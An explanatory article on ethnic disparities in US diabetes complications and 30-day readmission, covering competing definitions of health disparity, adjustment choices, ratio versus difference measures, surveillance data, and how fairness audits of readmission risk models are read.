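# Ethnic disparities in diabetes complications and hospital readmission, and what they mean for fairness audits of clinical models

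## Diabetes, readmission and fairness audits: the background

Diabetes is a chronic disease in which sugar builds up in the blood. In type 1, the body makes too little insulin, the hormone that moves sugar into cells. In type 2, which accounts for 90 to 95% of diagnosed cases in adults, the body cannot use insulin properly. Over years, diabetes can cause complications in the eyes, kidneys, nerves, heart and legs. People with diabetes are also admitted to hospital, and readmitted soon after discharge, more often than people without it. In the United States, rates of complications and readmission differ between ethnic groups. The size of these differences depends on the outcome measured, the groups compared and the source of the data. A difference is a disparity only if it is unjust or avoidable under a stated definition.

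Hospitals and health plans use statistical models to identify patients who are likely to be readmitted or who need extra care. A fairness audit compares such a model's errors, predictions or effects across groups of patients.

### What diabetes does to the body

About 40.1 million Americans, or one in eight, have diabetes, according to *A U.S. Report Card* from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). More than a quarter of the adults with diabetes don't know they have it. The American Diabetes Association's *Statistics About Diabetes* divides the same total, which CDC published in January 2026, into 29.1 million diagnosed and 11 million undiagnosed people. An earlier edition of CDC's *National Diabetes Statistics Report* estimated the total at 38.4 million for 2021.

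Diabetes complications are the acute or lasting harm the disease causes, and most of the lasting harm comes from damage to blood vessels. In *Long-Term Complications of Diabetes Mellitus*, a reference chapter for physicians, Brutsaert separates damage to small vessels from damage to large ones. Small vessels supply the retina, the kidneys' filters and the nerves. In the retina, tiny bulges form in the capillaries. Later, abnormal new vessels may grow and the center of the retina may swell, which can lead to blindness. In the kidneys, the filters thicken and scar, and the protein albumin leaks into the urine. This kidney disease affects 20 to 40% of adults with diabetes, some of whom progress to kidney failure and need dialysis or a transplant. Neither the eye disease nor the kidney disease causes symptoms early on, so early detection depends on testing.

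Nerve damage usually starts in the feet and hands. A person who has lost feeling in a foot may not notice that a shoe is rubbing. If the skin breaks, poor circulation slows healing and high blood sugar weakens the immune response, so the wound can become an infected ulcer and lead to amputation. Daily self-checks and a yearly foot examination can interrupt this sequence, so whether a person needs an amputation often depends on the care they received as well as the disease.

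Large-vessel damage in diabetes takes the form of atherosclerosis, the build-up of fatty deposits that narrows arteries. CDC's *How Diabetes Can Affect Your Body Infographic* lists heart attack, heart failure, stroke and reduced blood flow to the feet among the results. Brutsaert notes that tight control of blood sugar can prevent or delay much of the small-vessel damage, but on its own has lowered large-vessel risk only in type 1 diabetes. Blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking also affect that risk. Clinicians track blood sugar mainly with HbA1c, a blood test that reflects the average level over about three months. CDC estimates that in 2017 to 2020, 47.4% of adults with diagnosed diabetes had an HbA1c of 7% or higher, the usual treatment threshold, and only 11.1% met the goals for HbA1c, blood pressure, cholesterol and not smoking all at once.

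An acute crisis develops much faster. Umpierrez, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperglycaemic crises in adults with diabetes*, describe two kinds. In diabetic ketoacidosis, the body has so little working insulin that it burns fat instead of sugar, and acids called ketones accumulate in the blood. In the hyperglycemic hyperosmolar state, the body has enough insulin to hold ketones down, but blood sugar climbs very high and the patient becomes severely dehydrated. Infection and missed insulin are the most common triggers of both. Blood sugar can also fall dangerously low, a condition called hypoglycemia, usually as a side effect of treatment. Rewers, in *Acute Metabolic Complications in Diabetes*, includes it among the potentially life-threatening complications.

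Some of these outcomes are much more common than others. The CDC estimates that in 2020 adults with diabetes had 1.68 million hospital stays for major cardiovascular disease, 232,000 for a hyperglycemic crisis and 160,000 that involved the amputation of part of a leg or foot. In 2019, about 61,500 people developed kidney failure with diabetes as the primary cause.

### Readmission and the high-risk flag

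A readmission is an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. The standard definition comes from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over. CMS's *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* counts returns to the same hospital or another acute care hospital, whatever the main diagnosis, but excludes some planned stays. *Aiming for Fewer Hospital U-turns*, from the health policy research organization KFF, calls this an "all-cause" definition. If a patient goes home after a heart attack and comes back ten days later with pneumonia, that counts as a readmission.

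Researchers often adjust the rule slightly. Rodriguez-Gutierrez, Herrin and colleagues (2019), in *Racial and Ethnic Differences in 30-Day Hospital Readmissions Among US Adults*, followed 272,758 adults with diabetes through 467,324 hospital stays between 2009 and 2014. They excluded returns within a day of discharge because these might be continuations of the original stay. They found that about 10.7% of stays led to a readmission.

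Hospitals have a financial reason to predict readmissions. Since October 2012 Medicare has paid less to hospitals with excess readmissions, and CMS caps the cut at 3% of a hospital's base payments for the year. The program covers heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, chronic obstructive lung disease, coronary bypass surgery and planned hip or knee replacement. It doesn't cover diabetes, but many of the patients admitted for these conditions have diabetes. In data from Rodriguez-Gutierrez and colleagues, heart failure was among the three most common reasons for admission in every ethnic group, while diabetes accounted for 4 to 6% of stays. Most stays by patients with diabetes are therefore for other conditions, so a dataset of patients with diabetes is quite different from a dataset of stays for diabetes.

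Medicare is adding a measure of excess days in acute care after a hospital stay for diabetes, starting with payments for fiscal year 2029, according to CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), a summary of the payment rule issued in July. A Yale New Haven research center developed the measure under contract, according to CMS's *Diabetes EDAC TEP Meetings Summary Report* (2024). The measure is part of a reporting program in which hospitals lose money if they fail to submit data. Readmissions after sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, will count toward the separate readmission penalty from fiscal year 2030.

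A readmission model uses information available around discharge, such as age, diagnoses, earlier stays and medications, to estimate the probability that a patient will be readmitted. The hospital chooses a cutoff and flags patients above it as high-risk. A nurse may phone a flagged patient within a few days, or staff may spend longer on the discharge plan and book a clinic visit before the patient leaves. Some patients get a care manager, who keeps in touch for weeks and coordinates their doctors, drugs and equipment.

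A phone call could help someone who has just left hospital after a hyperglycemic crisis. For example, a nurse who learns on day three that the patient cannot afford insulin still has time to act. Umpierrez and colleagues report that 10 to 20% of these patients return to hospital, that 40 to 65% of those returns are for another crisis, and that most repeat crises happen within two weeks. In the US studies they reviewed, missed insulin triggered 41 to 60% of ketoacidosis cases.

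A readmission model's two kinds of error have different consequences. If the model misses a patient who will be readmitted, that patient goes home with ordinary care and bears most of the harm. If it flags a patient who would have been fine, the hospital uses some staff time and the patient takes an unnecessary call. Needless flags do more harm when places are limited. If a care management program has 50 places and 200 flagged patients, each needless flag may take a place from someone who needed it. The balance would change again if a flag led to something burdensome, such as a longer stay.

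### Ethnic categories in US records

US health data generally use categories that follow the census: White, Black, Hispanic, Asian, American Indian and Alaska Native, and Pacific Islander. Federal health tables usually put everyone of Hispanic origin in one group and divide the rest by race, hence labels such as "Black, non-Hispanic". These are social categories that reflect how American institutions classify people and how people describe themselves, and they are not based on a biological test. They can still matter a great deal for health because income, insurance, neighborhood and treatment by institutions also differ between these groups.

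Records capture ethnicity imperfectly. Rodriguez-Gutierrez and colleagues took it from insurance enrollment files and excluded 10,970 patients, 3.9% of the total, because the entry was missing or unknown. They used only four groups (White, Black, Hispanic and Asian), so their study, despite its size, gives no estimate for American Indian and Alaska Native adults, who have the highest rate of diagnosed diabetes in the United States. According to the American Diabetes Association, their rate was 15.7% in 2021 to 2023, compared with 12.2% for Black, 11.8% for Hispanic, 9.7% for Asian and 7.1% for White adults.

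Diabetes prevalence also varies widely within broad ethnic groups. In CDC-reported survey data from 2019 to 2021, 12.2% of Filipino adults and 6.1% of Korean adults had diagnosed diabetes, compared with 12.5% of Black adults and 8.5% of White adults. Hospital data usually record both Filipino and Korean patients as "Asian". Among Hispanic adults, prevalence ranged from 5.0% for people of South American origin to 13.3% for Puerto Ricans.

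Even with fixed categories, the size of a difference can depend on whether the figures are adjusted for age. In the same survey years, 10.3% of Hispanic and 8.5% of White adults had diagnosed diabetes, a gap of 1.8 percentage points. After CDC adjusted for age, the figures were 11.7% and 6.9%, a gap of 4.8 points. The raw gap is smaller because diabetes becomes more common with age and the Hispanic population is younger. Both gaps are correct, but the raw one describes how many patients a clinic will see, while the adjusted one is closer to the risk that a person of a given age faces.

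### What a fairness audit measures

In this invented example, a model scores 1,000 patients from one ethnic group as they leave hospital, and the hospital flags everyone with a predicted risk of 20% or more.

| Predicted risk | Patients | High-risk flag | Returned within 30 days | Did not return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | No | 25 | 475 |
| 10% | 300 | No | 30 | 270 |
| 20% | 150 | Yes | 30 | 120 |
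| 30% | 50 | Yes | 15 | 35 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 flagged | 100 | 900 |

The terms an auditor needs can all be read off this table:

- The **label** is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, in this case a return within 30 days.
- The **base rate** is the share of the group with that outcome: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.
- The **false negative rate** is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model marked as low risk. Of the 100 who returned, 55 had no flag, so the rate is 55%.
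- The **false positive rate** is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model marked as high risk: 155 of 900, or about 17%.
- **Calibration** is agreement between predicted and observed risk. Of the 150 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, 30 returned, which is exactly 20%, and the other rows match as well.

This model is perfectly calibrated but still misses more than half of the patients who are readmitted, because low-risk patients are so numerous that they account for most readmissions. If the hospital lowered the cutoff to 10%, it would flag 500 people, the false negative rate would drop to 25% and the false positive rate would rise to about 47%. Calibration would not change. Error rates therefore depend partly on where the hospital sets the cutoff, which is a staffing decision, so an audit that reports them without the cutoff is incomplete.

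Auditors also use the observed-to-expected ratio, the number of events in a group divided by the number the model predicts. The overall ratio in the table is 100 divided by 100, or 1. If 45 of the patients in the 20% row had returned instead of 30, the ratio for that row would be 1.5, and the model would understate their risk.

A fairness audit draws up such a table for each group and compares them. If the false negative rate is higher in one group, a larger share of that group's patients who will be readmitted go home without help. If a group's observed risk is higher than its predicted risk, its members are ranked too low for help. These comparisons can disagree. In the data of Rodriguez-Gutierrez and colleagues, readmission rates ranged from 9.9% of stays by Asian patients to 12.2% of stays by Black patients. When base rates differ between groups, a model generally cannot have both good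 calibration in every group and equal error rates.

All of these measures treat the label as accurate, but it can differ from the need it stands for. A patient who dies at home in the second week counts as not readmitted, as does one whom an emergency department treats and sends home. The second case is common with hypoglycemia. CDC reports that in 2020, emergency departments admitted 25.1% of patients with hypoglycemia, compared with 84.4% of those with a hyperglycemic crisis. A readmission label will therefore include most emergencies from high blood sugar and miss most of those from low blood sugar, and a model can match that label perfectly without anyone noticing the omission.

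Most audits test a model on past hospital stays, drawn from the same kind of records that developers used to build it. To be included in a comparison of ethnic groups with diabetes, a person needs a diagnosis, a hospital admission and a recorded ethnicity. National surveys include some people who lack one or more of these. One such survey tested the blood of a national sample of adults from 2017 to 2020. CDC's published results imply that about a third of Asian adults with diabetes were undiagnosed, compared with about a fifth of White adults with the condition. The estimates are imprecise and their ranges overlap, but hospital records alone could not have revealed even a possible difference.

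Small numbers are another limit. At the national rate of 6.8 amputation stays a year per 1,000 adults with diabetes, a health system with 5,000 such patients would see about 34 a year, too few to compare five or six ethnic groups. National data contain enough cases, but they describe the whole country rather than the patients a particular model scores. An auditor therefore needs to know what population evidence can add to the model's own test data.

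## When a difference between groups counts as a disparity

Researchers disagree about which ethnic differences in complications and readmission are disparities. Some group differences are easy to classify. Braveman (2014), in *What Are Health Disparities and Health Equity*, says it is not a disparity that old people have worse health than young adults, or that professional tennis players injure their arms more often than other people. Ethnic differences in readmission are harder to classify because they usually have several causes, and people judge those causes differently. Carter-Pokras and Baquet (2002), in *What is a "health disparity"?*, found that the term had "a number of very different meanings" in American health policy. Even two federal programs that aimed to eliminate disparities differed in scope. The definition also determines what an analyst should adjust for, and therefore how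 large the disparity is.

### The main definitions

Margaret Whitehead, a British public health researcher, wrote the most widely used definition in the early 1990s. She defined health inequalities, the usual term outside the United States, as differences that are unnecessary and avoidable and also "unfair and unjust". Avoidability is a fairly uncontroversial requirement, since an inevitable gap in life expectancy is hard to call an injustice (*Justice, Inequality, and Health*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Unfairness is harder to define, and Whitehead explained it mostly through examples, such as gaps in life expectancy between social classes. In *Health Disparities and Health Equity*, Braveman (2006) praises the definition's clarity but objects that people have very different ideas of what is unfair. For instance, many Americans think affirmative action serves fairness, while others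 disagree.

Braveman defines a health disparity as a difference in which socially disadvantaged groups systematically have worse health, or greater health risks, than more advantaged groups, and which policy could change. Social advantage means a group's position in a hierarchy of wealth, power or prestige. "Systematically" rules out chance and one-off differences. Under this definition, nobody has to prove that a particular gap is unjust, and in the 2014 article Braveman adds that "we do not have to know the causes" either. Such a gap is inequitable because it adds ill health to an existing disadvantage, and ill health makes the disadvantage harder to escape. If millionaires had a higher rate of some disease than everyone else, that would not be a disparity, because the definition covers only differences in which disadvantaged groups do worse.

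The third definition concerns health care. In 1999 Congress asked for a study of ethnic differences in care that known factors, such as insurance and ability to pay, do not explain. A committee of the Institute of Medicine, now the National Academies' health division, responded with *Unequal Treatment* (2003). The committee defined disparities as ethnic differences in the quality of care that are "not due to access-related factors" or to clinical need, patients' preferences or the appropriateness of the treatment. That leaves differences that arise from how health systems operate, including the laws and regulations around them, and from discrimination, by which the committee meant bias, stereotyping and uncertainty in the encounter between clinician and patient. The committee added that these were not legal definitions.

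The committee counted a choice as a preference only if the patient fully understood the options. If a patient turns down a follow-up visit because nobody explained its purpose in a language the patient speaks, the refusal may be part of the disparity.

Federal definitions of health disparities have moved from plain differences toward disadvantage, though not consistently. The first National Institutes of Health (NIH) definition, from 1999, covers any difference in disease or death among "specific population groups in the United States"; it is reprinted in *Health Disparity*, from the Center for the Elimination of Minority Health Disparities. A law passed in 2000, now in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* title, defines a "health disparity population" as one that the director of NIH's institute for minority health decides has a significant disparity in its overall rate of disease,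 death or survival compared with the general population. The law does not define "disparity" or include a test of unfairness. Another section of the U.S. Code lets the director of the federal agency for research on health care add populations.

The Department of Health and Human Services uses wording much closer to Braveman's in Healthy People 2030, its national health goals for the decade. It defines a disparity as a difference "closely linked with social, economic, and/or environmental disadvantage" that harms groups who have faced greater obstacles to health. *Ending Unequal Treatment* (2024), the National Academies' follow-up to the 2003 study, quotes this definition but mostly uses the word "inequities" to stress that the differences are avoidable and unfair.

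The Healthy People wording is still online in 2026. In 2025, federal employees took down health pages to comply with executive orders on diversity and gender identity. The administration then agreed in a court settlement to restore them as they stood on January 29, 2025, according to *Court order prompts HHS to restore public health webpages* (2025), a notice from AONL, a nursing leadership organization. The restored page, Healthy People 2030's *About Disparities Data*, now carries a statement in which the department rejects the page and warns that it may change or remove the content, within the terms of the court's order. The National Cancer Institute's list of affected groups is nearly the same but leaves out gender identity. Both lists include racial and ethnic groups.

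### One gap under each definition

An invented example shows how much these definitions differ. Two groups of patients with diabetes leave hospital. Group A is socially advantaged, group B is disadvantaged, and both have the same mix of ages. Within 30 days, 10% of group A and 16% of group B are readmitted. Every patient has a baseline readmission risk of 6%, and the factors in the other rows of the table add to it. For simplicity, the factors occur independently within each group.

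| Source of risk | Points added per patient affected | Share of A | Share of B | Points in A's rate | Points in B's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting risk | 6 | 100% | 100% | 6 | 6 |
| Severe illness | 8 | 25% | 50% | 2 | 4 |
| Low income | 4 | 25% | 50% | 1 | 2 |
| Weaker hospital | 5 | 20% | 60% | 1 | 3 |
| Unexplained | 1 | 0% | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Readmission rate | | | | 10% | 16% |

The unadjusted gap is 6 percentage points. Adjusting for clinical need means estimating group B's rate if only 25% of its members were severely ill, as in group A. That rate would be 14%, which leaves a gap of 4 points. If group B also had group A's incomes, its rate would be 13% and the gap 3 points. If its members were also treated at group A's hospitals, the rate would be 11% and the gap 1 point.

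| Definition | What the analyst adjusts for | Disparity in points |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, 1999 | Nothing | 6 |
| Federal statute | Nothing, but the comparison is with the whole population | 4.8 |
| Braveman, Healthy People 2030 | Nothing in this example | 6 |
| Whitehead | Whatever is unavoidable or fair | 6 or less |
| Institute of Medicine, original text | Clinical need and income | 3 |
| Institute of Medicine, common later use | Clinical need | 4 |

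The statutory figure is based on the assumption that group B makes up a fifth of the population. This gives an overall rate of 11.2%, 4.8 points below the rate for group B.

Under Whitehead's definition, someone has to judge each row. If policy could have prevented all of group B's extra severe illness, the disparity is 6 points. If half of that illness would have occurred under any policy, the disparity is 5 points. Whitehead defined equity in care, as distinct from health, as equal use of care for equal need and equal quality for everyone. Under that standard, an analyst adjusts for need and gets a disparity of 4 points.

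The Institute of Medicine definition is the hardest to apply. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (Wang, Weiner and colleagues, 2024) adopts it for readmission, although readmission depends partly on health and partly on care. The National Academies committee named income, insurance and geography as factors to hold constant, which in this example leaves 3 points. The hospital row could be either counted or subtracted. The committee considered the operation of health systems a source of disparity, so a gap that arises because some hospitals are worse than others should count. But it also listed the scarcity of facilities in minority neighborhoods among the barriers to access. If group B's patients use weaker hospitals only because there are no others nearby, an analyst could reasonably subtract those 2 points and report a disparity of 1.

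Some later researchers leave out the access clause. *Associations of Individual- and Neighborhood-Level Factors with Racial and Ethnic Disparities*, a 2026 study of late dementia diagnosis, describes the Institute of Medicine definition as a difference that is not justified by health status or clinical need. To make patients clinically comparable, the researchers adjusted for age, gender, other illnesses, cognition and difficulty with daily activities, but not for income. The same approach would give a disparity of 4 points here. Two studies can therefore cite the same definition, analyze the same patients and report different disparities, so the list of adjustments is more useful to a reader than the citation.

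The last remaining point is the closest of these figures to what the 2003 committee called discrimination, but it measures discrimination poorly. It would include the effect of any differences in severity of illness that the records miss, and it would leave out bias that works through the factors in the other rows, for example if doctors refer group B's patients to weaker hospitals.

### Whether adjustment hides part of the injustice

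The main objection to adjusting for income is that low income may result from discrimination. Suppose group B is poorer because employers, lenders and school systems treated its members' families worse. Adjusting for income then removes from the estimate some of the harm the analyst set out to measure. Braveman gives the examples of residential segregation and local school funding, which can pass disadvantage from one generation to the next even when nobody now intends it.

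The National Academies committee largely accepted this. It described housing segregation as partly a by-product of racism and called the attempt to separate access from quality "an artificial exercise". It separated them anyway because Congress had asked about care beyond the effects of access. Its definition of disparity therefore excludes access barriers, which it thought were probably the most important obstacle to equitable care.

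Adjusting for earlier illness raises the same difficulty. A patient may arrive with an infected foot ulcer because nobody had examined the foot for years. The infection is then a clinical need, so adjusting for need treats the extra risk of readmission as legitimate. If all of group B's extra severe illness arose this way, the 2 points that the adjustment removes would result from earlier unequal care.

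There is a good reason to adjust at least for illness. A ward that discharges sicker patients will see more of them return, however well it treats them, so an outsider can learn very little about its care from an unadjusted readmission rate. Someone can believe that the illness is unjust and still want to know whether this hospital treats equally sick patients equally well. The adjusted 4-point gap comes closer to measuring that, while the unadjusted 6-point gap shows how much more often group B's patients are readmitted.

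Another reply is that adjustment can help locate the source of a disparity without excusing it. *Propensity score analysis for health care disparities*, a paper on statistical methods, describes an earlier study of emergency general surgery. The researchers reweighted White patients to resemble Black patients, first in age and sex and then in other characteristics and in the hospital that treated them. The gap in outcomes shrank substantially once they included hospital. The conclusion was that hospitals are an important source of the disparity and that improving them may be critical. A reader who counted only the smaller gap as a disparity would have concluded nearly the opposite, that the part linked to hospitals was not a disparity.

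The paper also describes Jackson and VanderWeele's method, which handles the income problem more directly. In their example, the analyst estimates how far a gap in wages would shrink if a gap in education disappeared but the association between race and childhood circumstances stayed the same. For readmission, an analyst could estimate how far the gap would shrink if hospital quality were equal but the difference in income remained. The estimate depends on the assumption that the factor being equalized causes the outcome. If patients at weaker hospitals are also sicker in ways that aren't recorded, better hospitals would prevent fewer readmissions than estimated.

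It seems best to publish the estimate from each step of adjustment. Rodriguez-Gutierrez and colleagues adjusted in steps in their 2019 readmission study, so readers can see how much of the difference each set of variables removes. People who disagree about which estimate to call a "disparity" can still use all of them.

Between 1998 and 2003, a team at the World Health Organization objected to comparing social groups at all, arguing that group comparisons prejudge the causes of ill health and hide differences within groups. It measured inequality across individuals instead, and ranked 107 countries by inequality in infant mortality. The organization dropped this approach when its leadership changed in 2003. Braveman replies that such a measure compares the sickest people with the healthiest and cannot show whether the sickest are also the poor or the excluded. For a study of ethnic disparities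 Braveman is surely right, since the measure does not distinguish ethnic groups. But the team's concern about hidden differences still applies to broad categories such as "Asian".

### Ratios, differences and reference groups

After everyone agrees on the adjustments, the analyst still has to choose how to express the gap. Suppose care improves for both groups over several years.

| | Group A returned | Group B returned | Difference | Ratio of readmission rates (B to A) | Ratio of rates of not returning (A to B) |
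|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10% | 16% | 6 points | 1.60 | 1.07 |
| Later year | 5% | 9% | 4 points | 1.80 | 1.04 |

Group A had 100 readmissions per 1,000 patients in the first year and 50 in the later year, while group B had 160 and then 90. The difference between the groups fell by a third, from 60 to 40 per 1,000, but the ratio of their rates rose from 1.6 to 1.8 because group A's rate fell by a larger proportion. The gap therefore narrowed if measured as a difference and widened if measured as a ratio.

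In the last column, which counts patients who stayed out of hospital, the ratio is much closer to 1 and falls over time. The difference between groups is the same whether the analyst counts harm or its absence, but the ratio changes. Healthy People 2030 therefore uses a convention. For a goal such as reducing suicide, analysts divide each group's rate by the lowest one. For a goal such as increasing the share of people with a regular doctor, they divide the highest rate by each of the others. This keeps the ratio from falling below 1, but its size still depends on whether the goal was written as reducing a bad outcome or increasing a good one.

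Many studies in this field report odds ratios. The odds of readmission in the first year are 16 to 84 in group B and 10 to 90 in group A, which gives an odds ratio of 1.71. If the analyst counts patients who stayed out instead, the odds ratio is 1 divided by 1.71, so this measure does not have the problem in the last column. But readers often take an odds ratio of 1.71 to mean "71% more likely", when group B's patients are 60% more likely to be readmitted.

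Braveman considers both absolute and relative measures meaningful. It is practical to give the two underlying rates, because readers can calculate both measures from them. The rates also show when a gap has narrowed because one group's outcomes got worse. If group A's rate rose to 14% while group B's stayed at 16%, the difference and the ratio would both shrink although nobody was better off. In the 2014 article, Braveman counts a smaller gap as progress only when it comes from better health among the disadvantaged.

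The next choice is the reference group. American studies usually compare every other group with White people. Braveman prefers the most socially advantaged group, arguing that the right to health means a right to the level of health the most privileged enjoy. Healthy People 2030 uses the group with the best rate. One argument for this is that other groups could in theory achieve that rate too.

These rules agree for diagnosed diabetes. The American Diabetes Association's figures range from 7.1% for White adults to 15.7% for American Indian and Alaska Native adults. By Healthy People's method, the largest difference is therefore 8.6 points and the largest ratio is 2.2. The method's summary ratio, which compares the reference rate with the average of all the other groups' rates, is 1.7 for the same figures. This average does not show how much higher the rate is among American Indian and Alaska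 Native adults.

The best-rate rule and Braveman's definition give different results for readmission. Asian patients had the lowest rate in the 2019 study, so the best-rate rule would count any excess among White patients toward the disparity. Braveman's definition would exclude that excess because White patients are not the socially disadvantaged group. Braveman worries that the best-rate rule could direct money meant for disadvantaged groups to privileged ones that happen to do badly on one outcome.

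Under this rule, a small group can also become the reference group by chance in a single year, because Healthy People's analysts do not require the lowest rate to be significantly lower than the others. They do simulate 25,000 sets of group rates to estimate how uncertain the ranking is. A hospital with a few dozen patients in some groups would do better to choose its reference group in advance.

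The total population is a poor reference for large groups because it includes the group being compared. When group B is a fifth of the population, its 16% rate is 4.8 points above the average of 11.2%. If it were half the population, the average would be 13% and the gap would be only 3 points, with no change in any patient's risk.

Age adjustment is the least disputed correction, since few people regard the worse health of older adults as a disparity. It widened the gap in diabetes between Hispanic and White adults, and it can also reveal a gap that the raw rates almost hide. Suppose one group's readmission rates are 5% for younger patients and 15% for older patients, while a second group's are 8% and 20%. If half of the first group is older but only a fifth of the second, the overall rates are 10% and 10.4%, even though the second group does worse at both ages. With the first group's age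 mix, the second group's rate would be 14%, a gap of 4 points. If both groups had the second group's mix, the gap would be 3.4 points, so the choice of standard population also matters a little.

Wang and colleagues found that, before any adjustment, 11.1% of White patients' hospital stays in Maryland and 12.8% of Black patients' stays led to an unplanned readmission. The White patients were 61 years old on average and the Black patients 54. If risk rises with age in those data, the gap between patients of the same age is wider than 1.7 points. Adjusting for how long a person has had diabetes would be more contentious than adjusting for age. If one group develops the disease earlier because of its living conditions, that adjustment removes part of the difference that Braveman's definition is meant to capture.

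### Disparities in health and in a model's performance

A model can perform differently across groups whether or not their health differs. Wang and colleagues use the Institute of Medicine's definition of disparity and separately define algorithmic bias as differences in a model's results or performance that may lead to unequal allocation or outcomes.

A difference in readmission rates and a difference in calibration can each occur without the other. Suppose a model predicts an average risk of 10% for group A and 16% for group B and is well calibrated in both. Their readmission rates still differ by 6 points. Suppose instead that 10% of each group is readmitted, but the model predicts 10% for group A and 6% for group B, perhaps because it lacks records from the hospitals where group B's earlier stays took place. The readmission rates are equal, but the observed-to-expected ratio for group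 B is 1.67.

A group with a higher readmission rate can have a lower false negative rate. In both Maryland and Florida, Black patients were readmitted more often than White patients, but Wang and colleagues found that the false negative rate was higher among White patients and the false positive rate higher among Black patients. The researchers warn against taking such figures at face value, because error rates can also reflect gaps in care and how patients use hospitals. If a model flags a Black patient who is never readmitted, that patient may have recovered well, or may have needed hospital care and not received it.

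Developers also have to decide what to adjust for when they choose a model's inputs. Suppose they build a model on group A from the first table and apply it to group B. If severe illness is the only input, the model predicts a 12% readmission rate for group B, and the observed-to-expected ratio is 16 divided by 12, or 1.33. Adding income raises the prediction to 13% and lowers the ratio to 1.23. Adding hospital as well raises the prediction to 15% and lowers the ratio to 1.07. The gap in readmission between the groups is 6 points in all three cases. Critics of adjustment want to keep income and hospital out of a disparity estimate because including them makes the disparity look smaller. But in a model that selects patients for extra help, including them brings group B's predicted risk closer to its true level, so more of its members get that help.

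## National surveillance of complications

Federal agencies track diabetes complications through several systems. The United States Renal Data System (USRDS) counts people who start dialysis or receive a kidney transplant. Samples of hospital records cover amputations and hyperglycemic crises, surveys cover eyesight, and death certificates cover mortality. The Office of Minority Health, part of the Department of Health and Human Services, compiles many of the results and compares each ethnic group with the total population. Some of its rates are per person in the population, and others are per person with diabetes. For an audit of patients with diabetes, the choice of denominator can matter as much as the choice of outcome.

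### The newest rates by group

Black Americans have much higher rates of some diabetes complications than the population as a whole, but a similar rate of impaired vision. The Office of Minority Health's *Diabetes and Black/African Americans* reports 332.2 new cases of kidney failure due to diabetes per million Black people in 2021, compared with 151.5 per million in the total population. For amputation, it reports 10.0 hospital stays per 1,000 among Black Americans in 2022, compared with 5.9 overall. In 2024, 26.0% of Black adults with diabetes had impaired vision, compared with 26.5% of all adults with diabetes.

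The table gives these comparisons as ratios and adds the office's figures for other groups. A dash means the office's summaries don't include that comparison.

| Measure | Rate per | Black | Hispanic | Asian | American Indian and Alaska Native | Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed diabetes, 2024 | Adult | 1.24 | 1.13 | 1.06 | 1.36 | About 1 |
| Kidney failure from diabetes, 2021 | Head of population | 2.19 | 1.81 | – | – | – |
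| Death from diabetes, 2022 | Head of population | 1.78 | 1.17 | 0.71 | Almost 2 | More than 2 |
| Amputation stays, 2022 | Adult with diabetes | 1.69 | – | – | – | – |
| Visual impairment | Adult with diabetes | 0.98 (2024) | 1.28 (2022) | 0.86 (2021) | – | – |

CDC's *Appendix B*, which sets out the methods behind its national statistics, describes its measure of severe vision difficulty as self-reported. The measure can therefore miss early retinal damage, which people may not notice, and include poor sight from cataracts that have little to do with diabetes. Similar percentages of Black adults and all adults reporting difficulty don't establish that diabetic eye disease is equally common in the two groups. Black adults with diagnosed diabetes are no less likely to have their eyes examined. In 2023, 71.8% had a yearly examination, compared with 66.0% of all adults with the diagnosis.

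None of these summaries gives a rate of hyperglycemic crisis for any ethnic group, so an auditor can't use them as a benchmark for these crises. The Office of Minority Health's *Diabetes and Hispanic/Latino Americans* has the closest figure, 42.5 hospital admissions per 100,000 Hispanic adults in 2020 for uncontrolled diabetes without complications. That category excludes hyperglycemic crises, and the office gives no national rate for comparison.

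### What the amputation rate counts

The Office of Minority Health labels its amputation rate "per 1,000 population", but the population here is people with diabetes. CDC's methods appendix shows that CDC divides hospital stays by the number of people with diabetes. If the denominator were all US adults, about 260 million people, a rate of 5.9 per 1,000 would mean about 1.5 million stays a year, whereas CDC counted 160,000 in 2020.

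Healthy People 2030 uses the same denominator. In *Reduce the rate of lower extremity amputations in adults with diagnosed diabetes*, the Office of Disease Prevention and Health Promotion, which runs the program, reports an age-adjusted rate of 6.1 per 1,000 adults with diagnosed diabetes in 2020, 6.2 in 2021, and 5.9 in 2022. CDC's 2020 figure of 6.8 is not adjusted for age. The office excludes amputations after injuries and counts hospital discharges rather than people, so a patient who has amputations in two separate hospital stays counts twice.

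In 2020, there were 46.6 amputation stays per 100,000 Hispanic adults, counting those with and without diabetes. The rate for Black adults, 10.0 per 1,000, covers only those with diabetes, and this difference in denominators explains most of the roughly twentyfold gap between the two rates. About 10.3% of Hispanic adults had diagnosed diabetes in 2019 to 2021, so their rate works out at roughly 4.5 per 1,000 adults with diabetes. Even this estimate can't safely be compared with the national rate, because it comes from a different agency's series, which may count different procedures.

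### From population rates to patients with diabetes

The kidney failure rates are per head of population, so they depend on both how many people have diabetes and how often those people's kidneys fail.

Kidney failure per head = share of people with diabetes × kidney failure rate among people with diabetes

Dividing the ratio of kidney failure rates by the ratio of diabetes prevalence therefore gives the ratio of kidney failure rates among people with diabetes. For Black people compared with the total population, that is 2.19 divided by 1.24, or roughly 1.8. In a million Black people, about 124,000 would have diabetes and 332 would develop kidney failure from it in a year, or 2.7 per 1,000 people with diabetes. In a million people from the total population, 100,000 would have diabetes and 152 would develop kidney failure from it, or 1.5 per 1,000.

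This estimate is rough because the kidney failure rates are age-adjusted and from 2021, while the diabetes percentages are unadjusted, from 2024, and cover only adults with a diagnosis. The effect of age can be sizable. Hispanic people had 1.81 times the national rate of kidney failure from diabetes in 2021. Dividing this by the unadjusted prevalence ratio for 2024, 1.13, gives 1.6, but dividing by the age-adjusted ratio for 2019 to 2021, 1.29, gives 1.4.

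The total population includes Black people, which brings the ratio closer to 1. If Black people are an eighth of the population, the same figures imply about 126 cases of kidney failure per million and a diabetes prevalence of about 9.7% among everyone else. The ratio among people with diabetes then rises from 1.8 to about 2.1.

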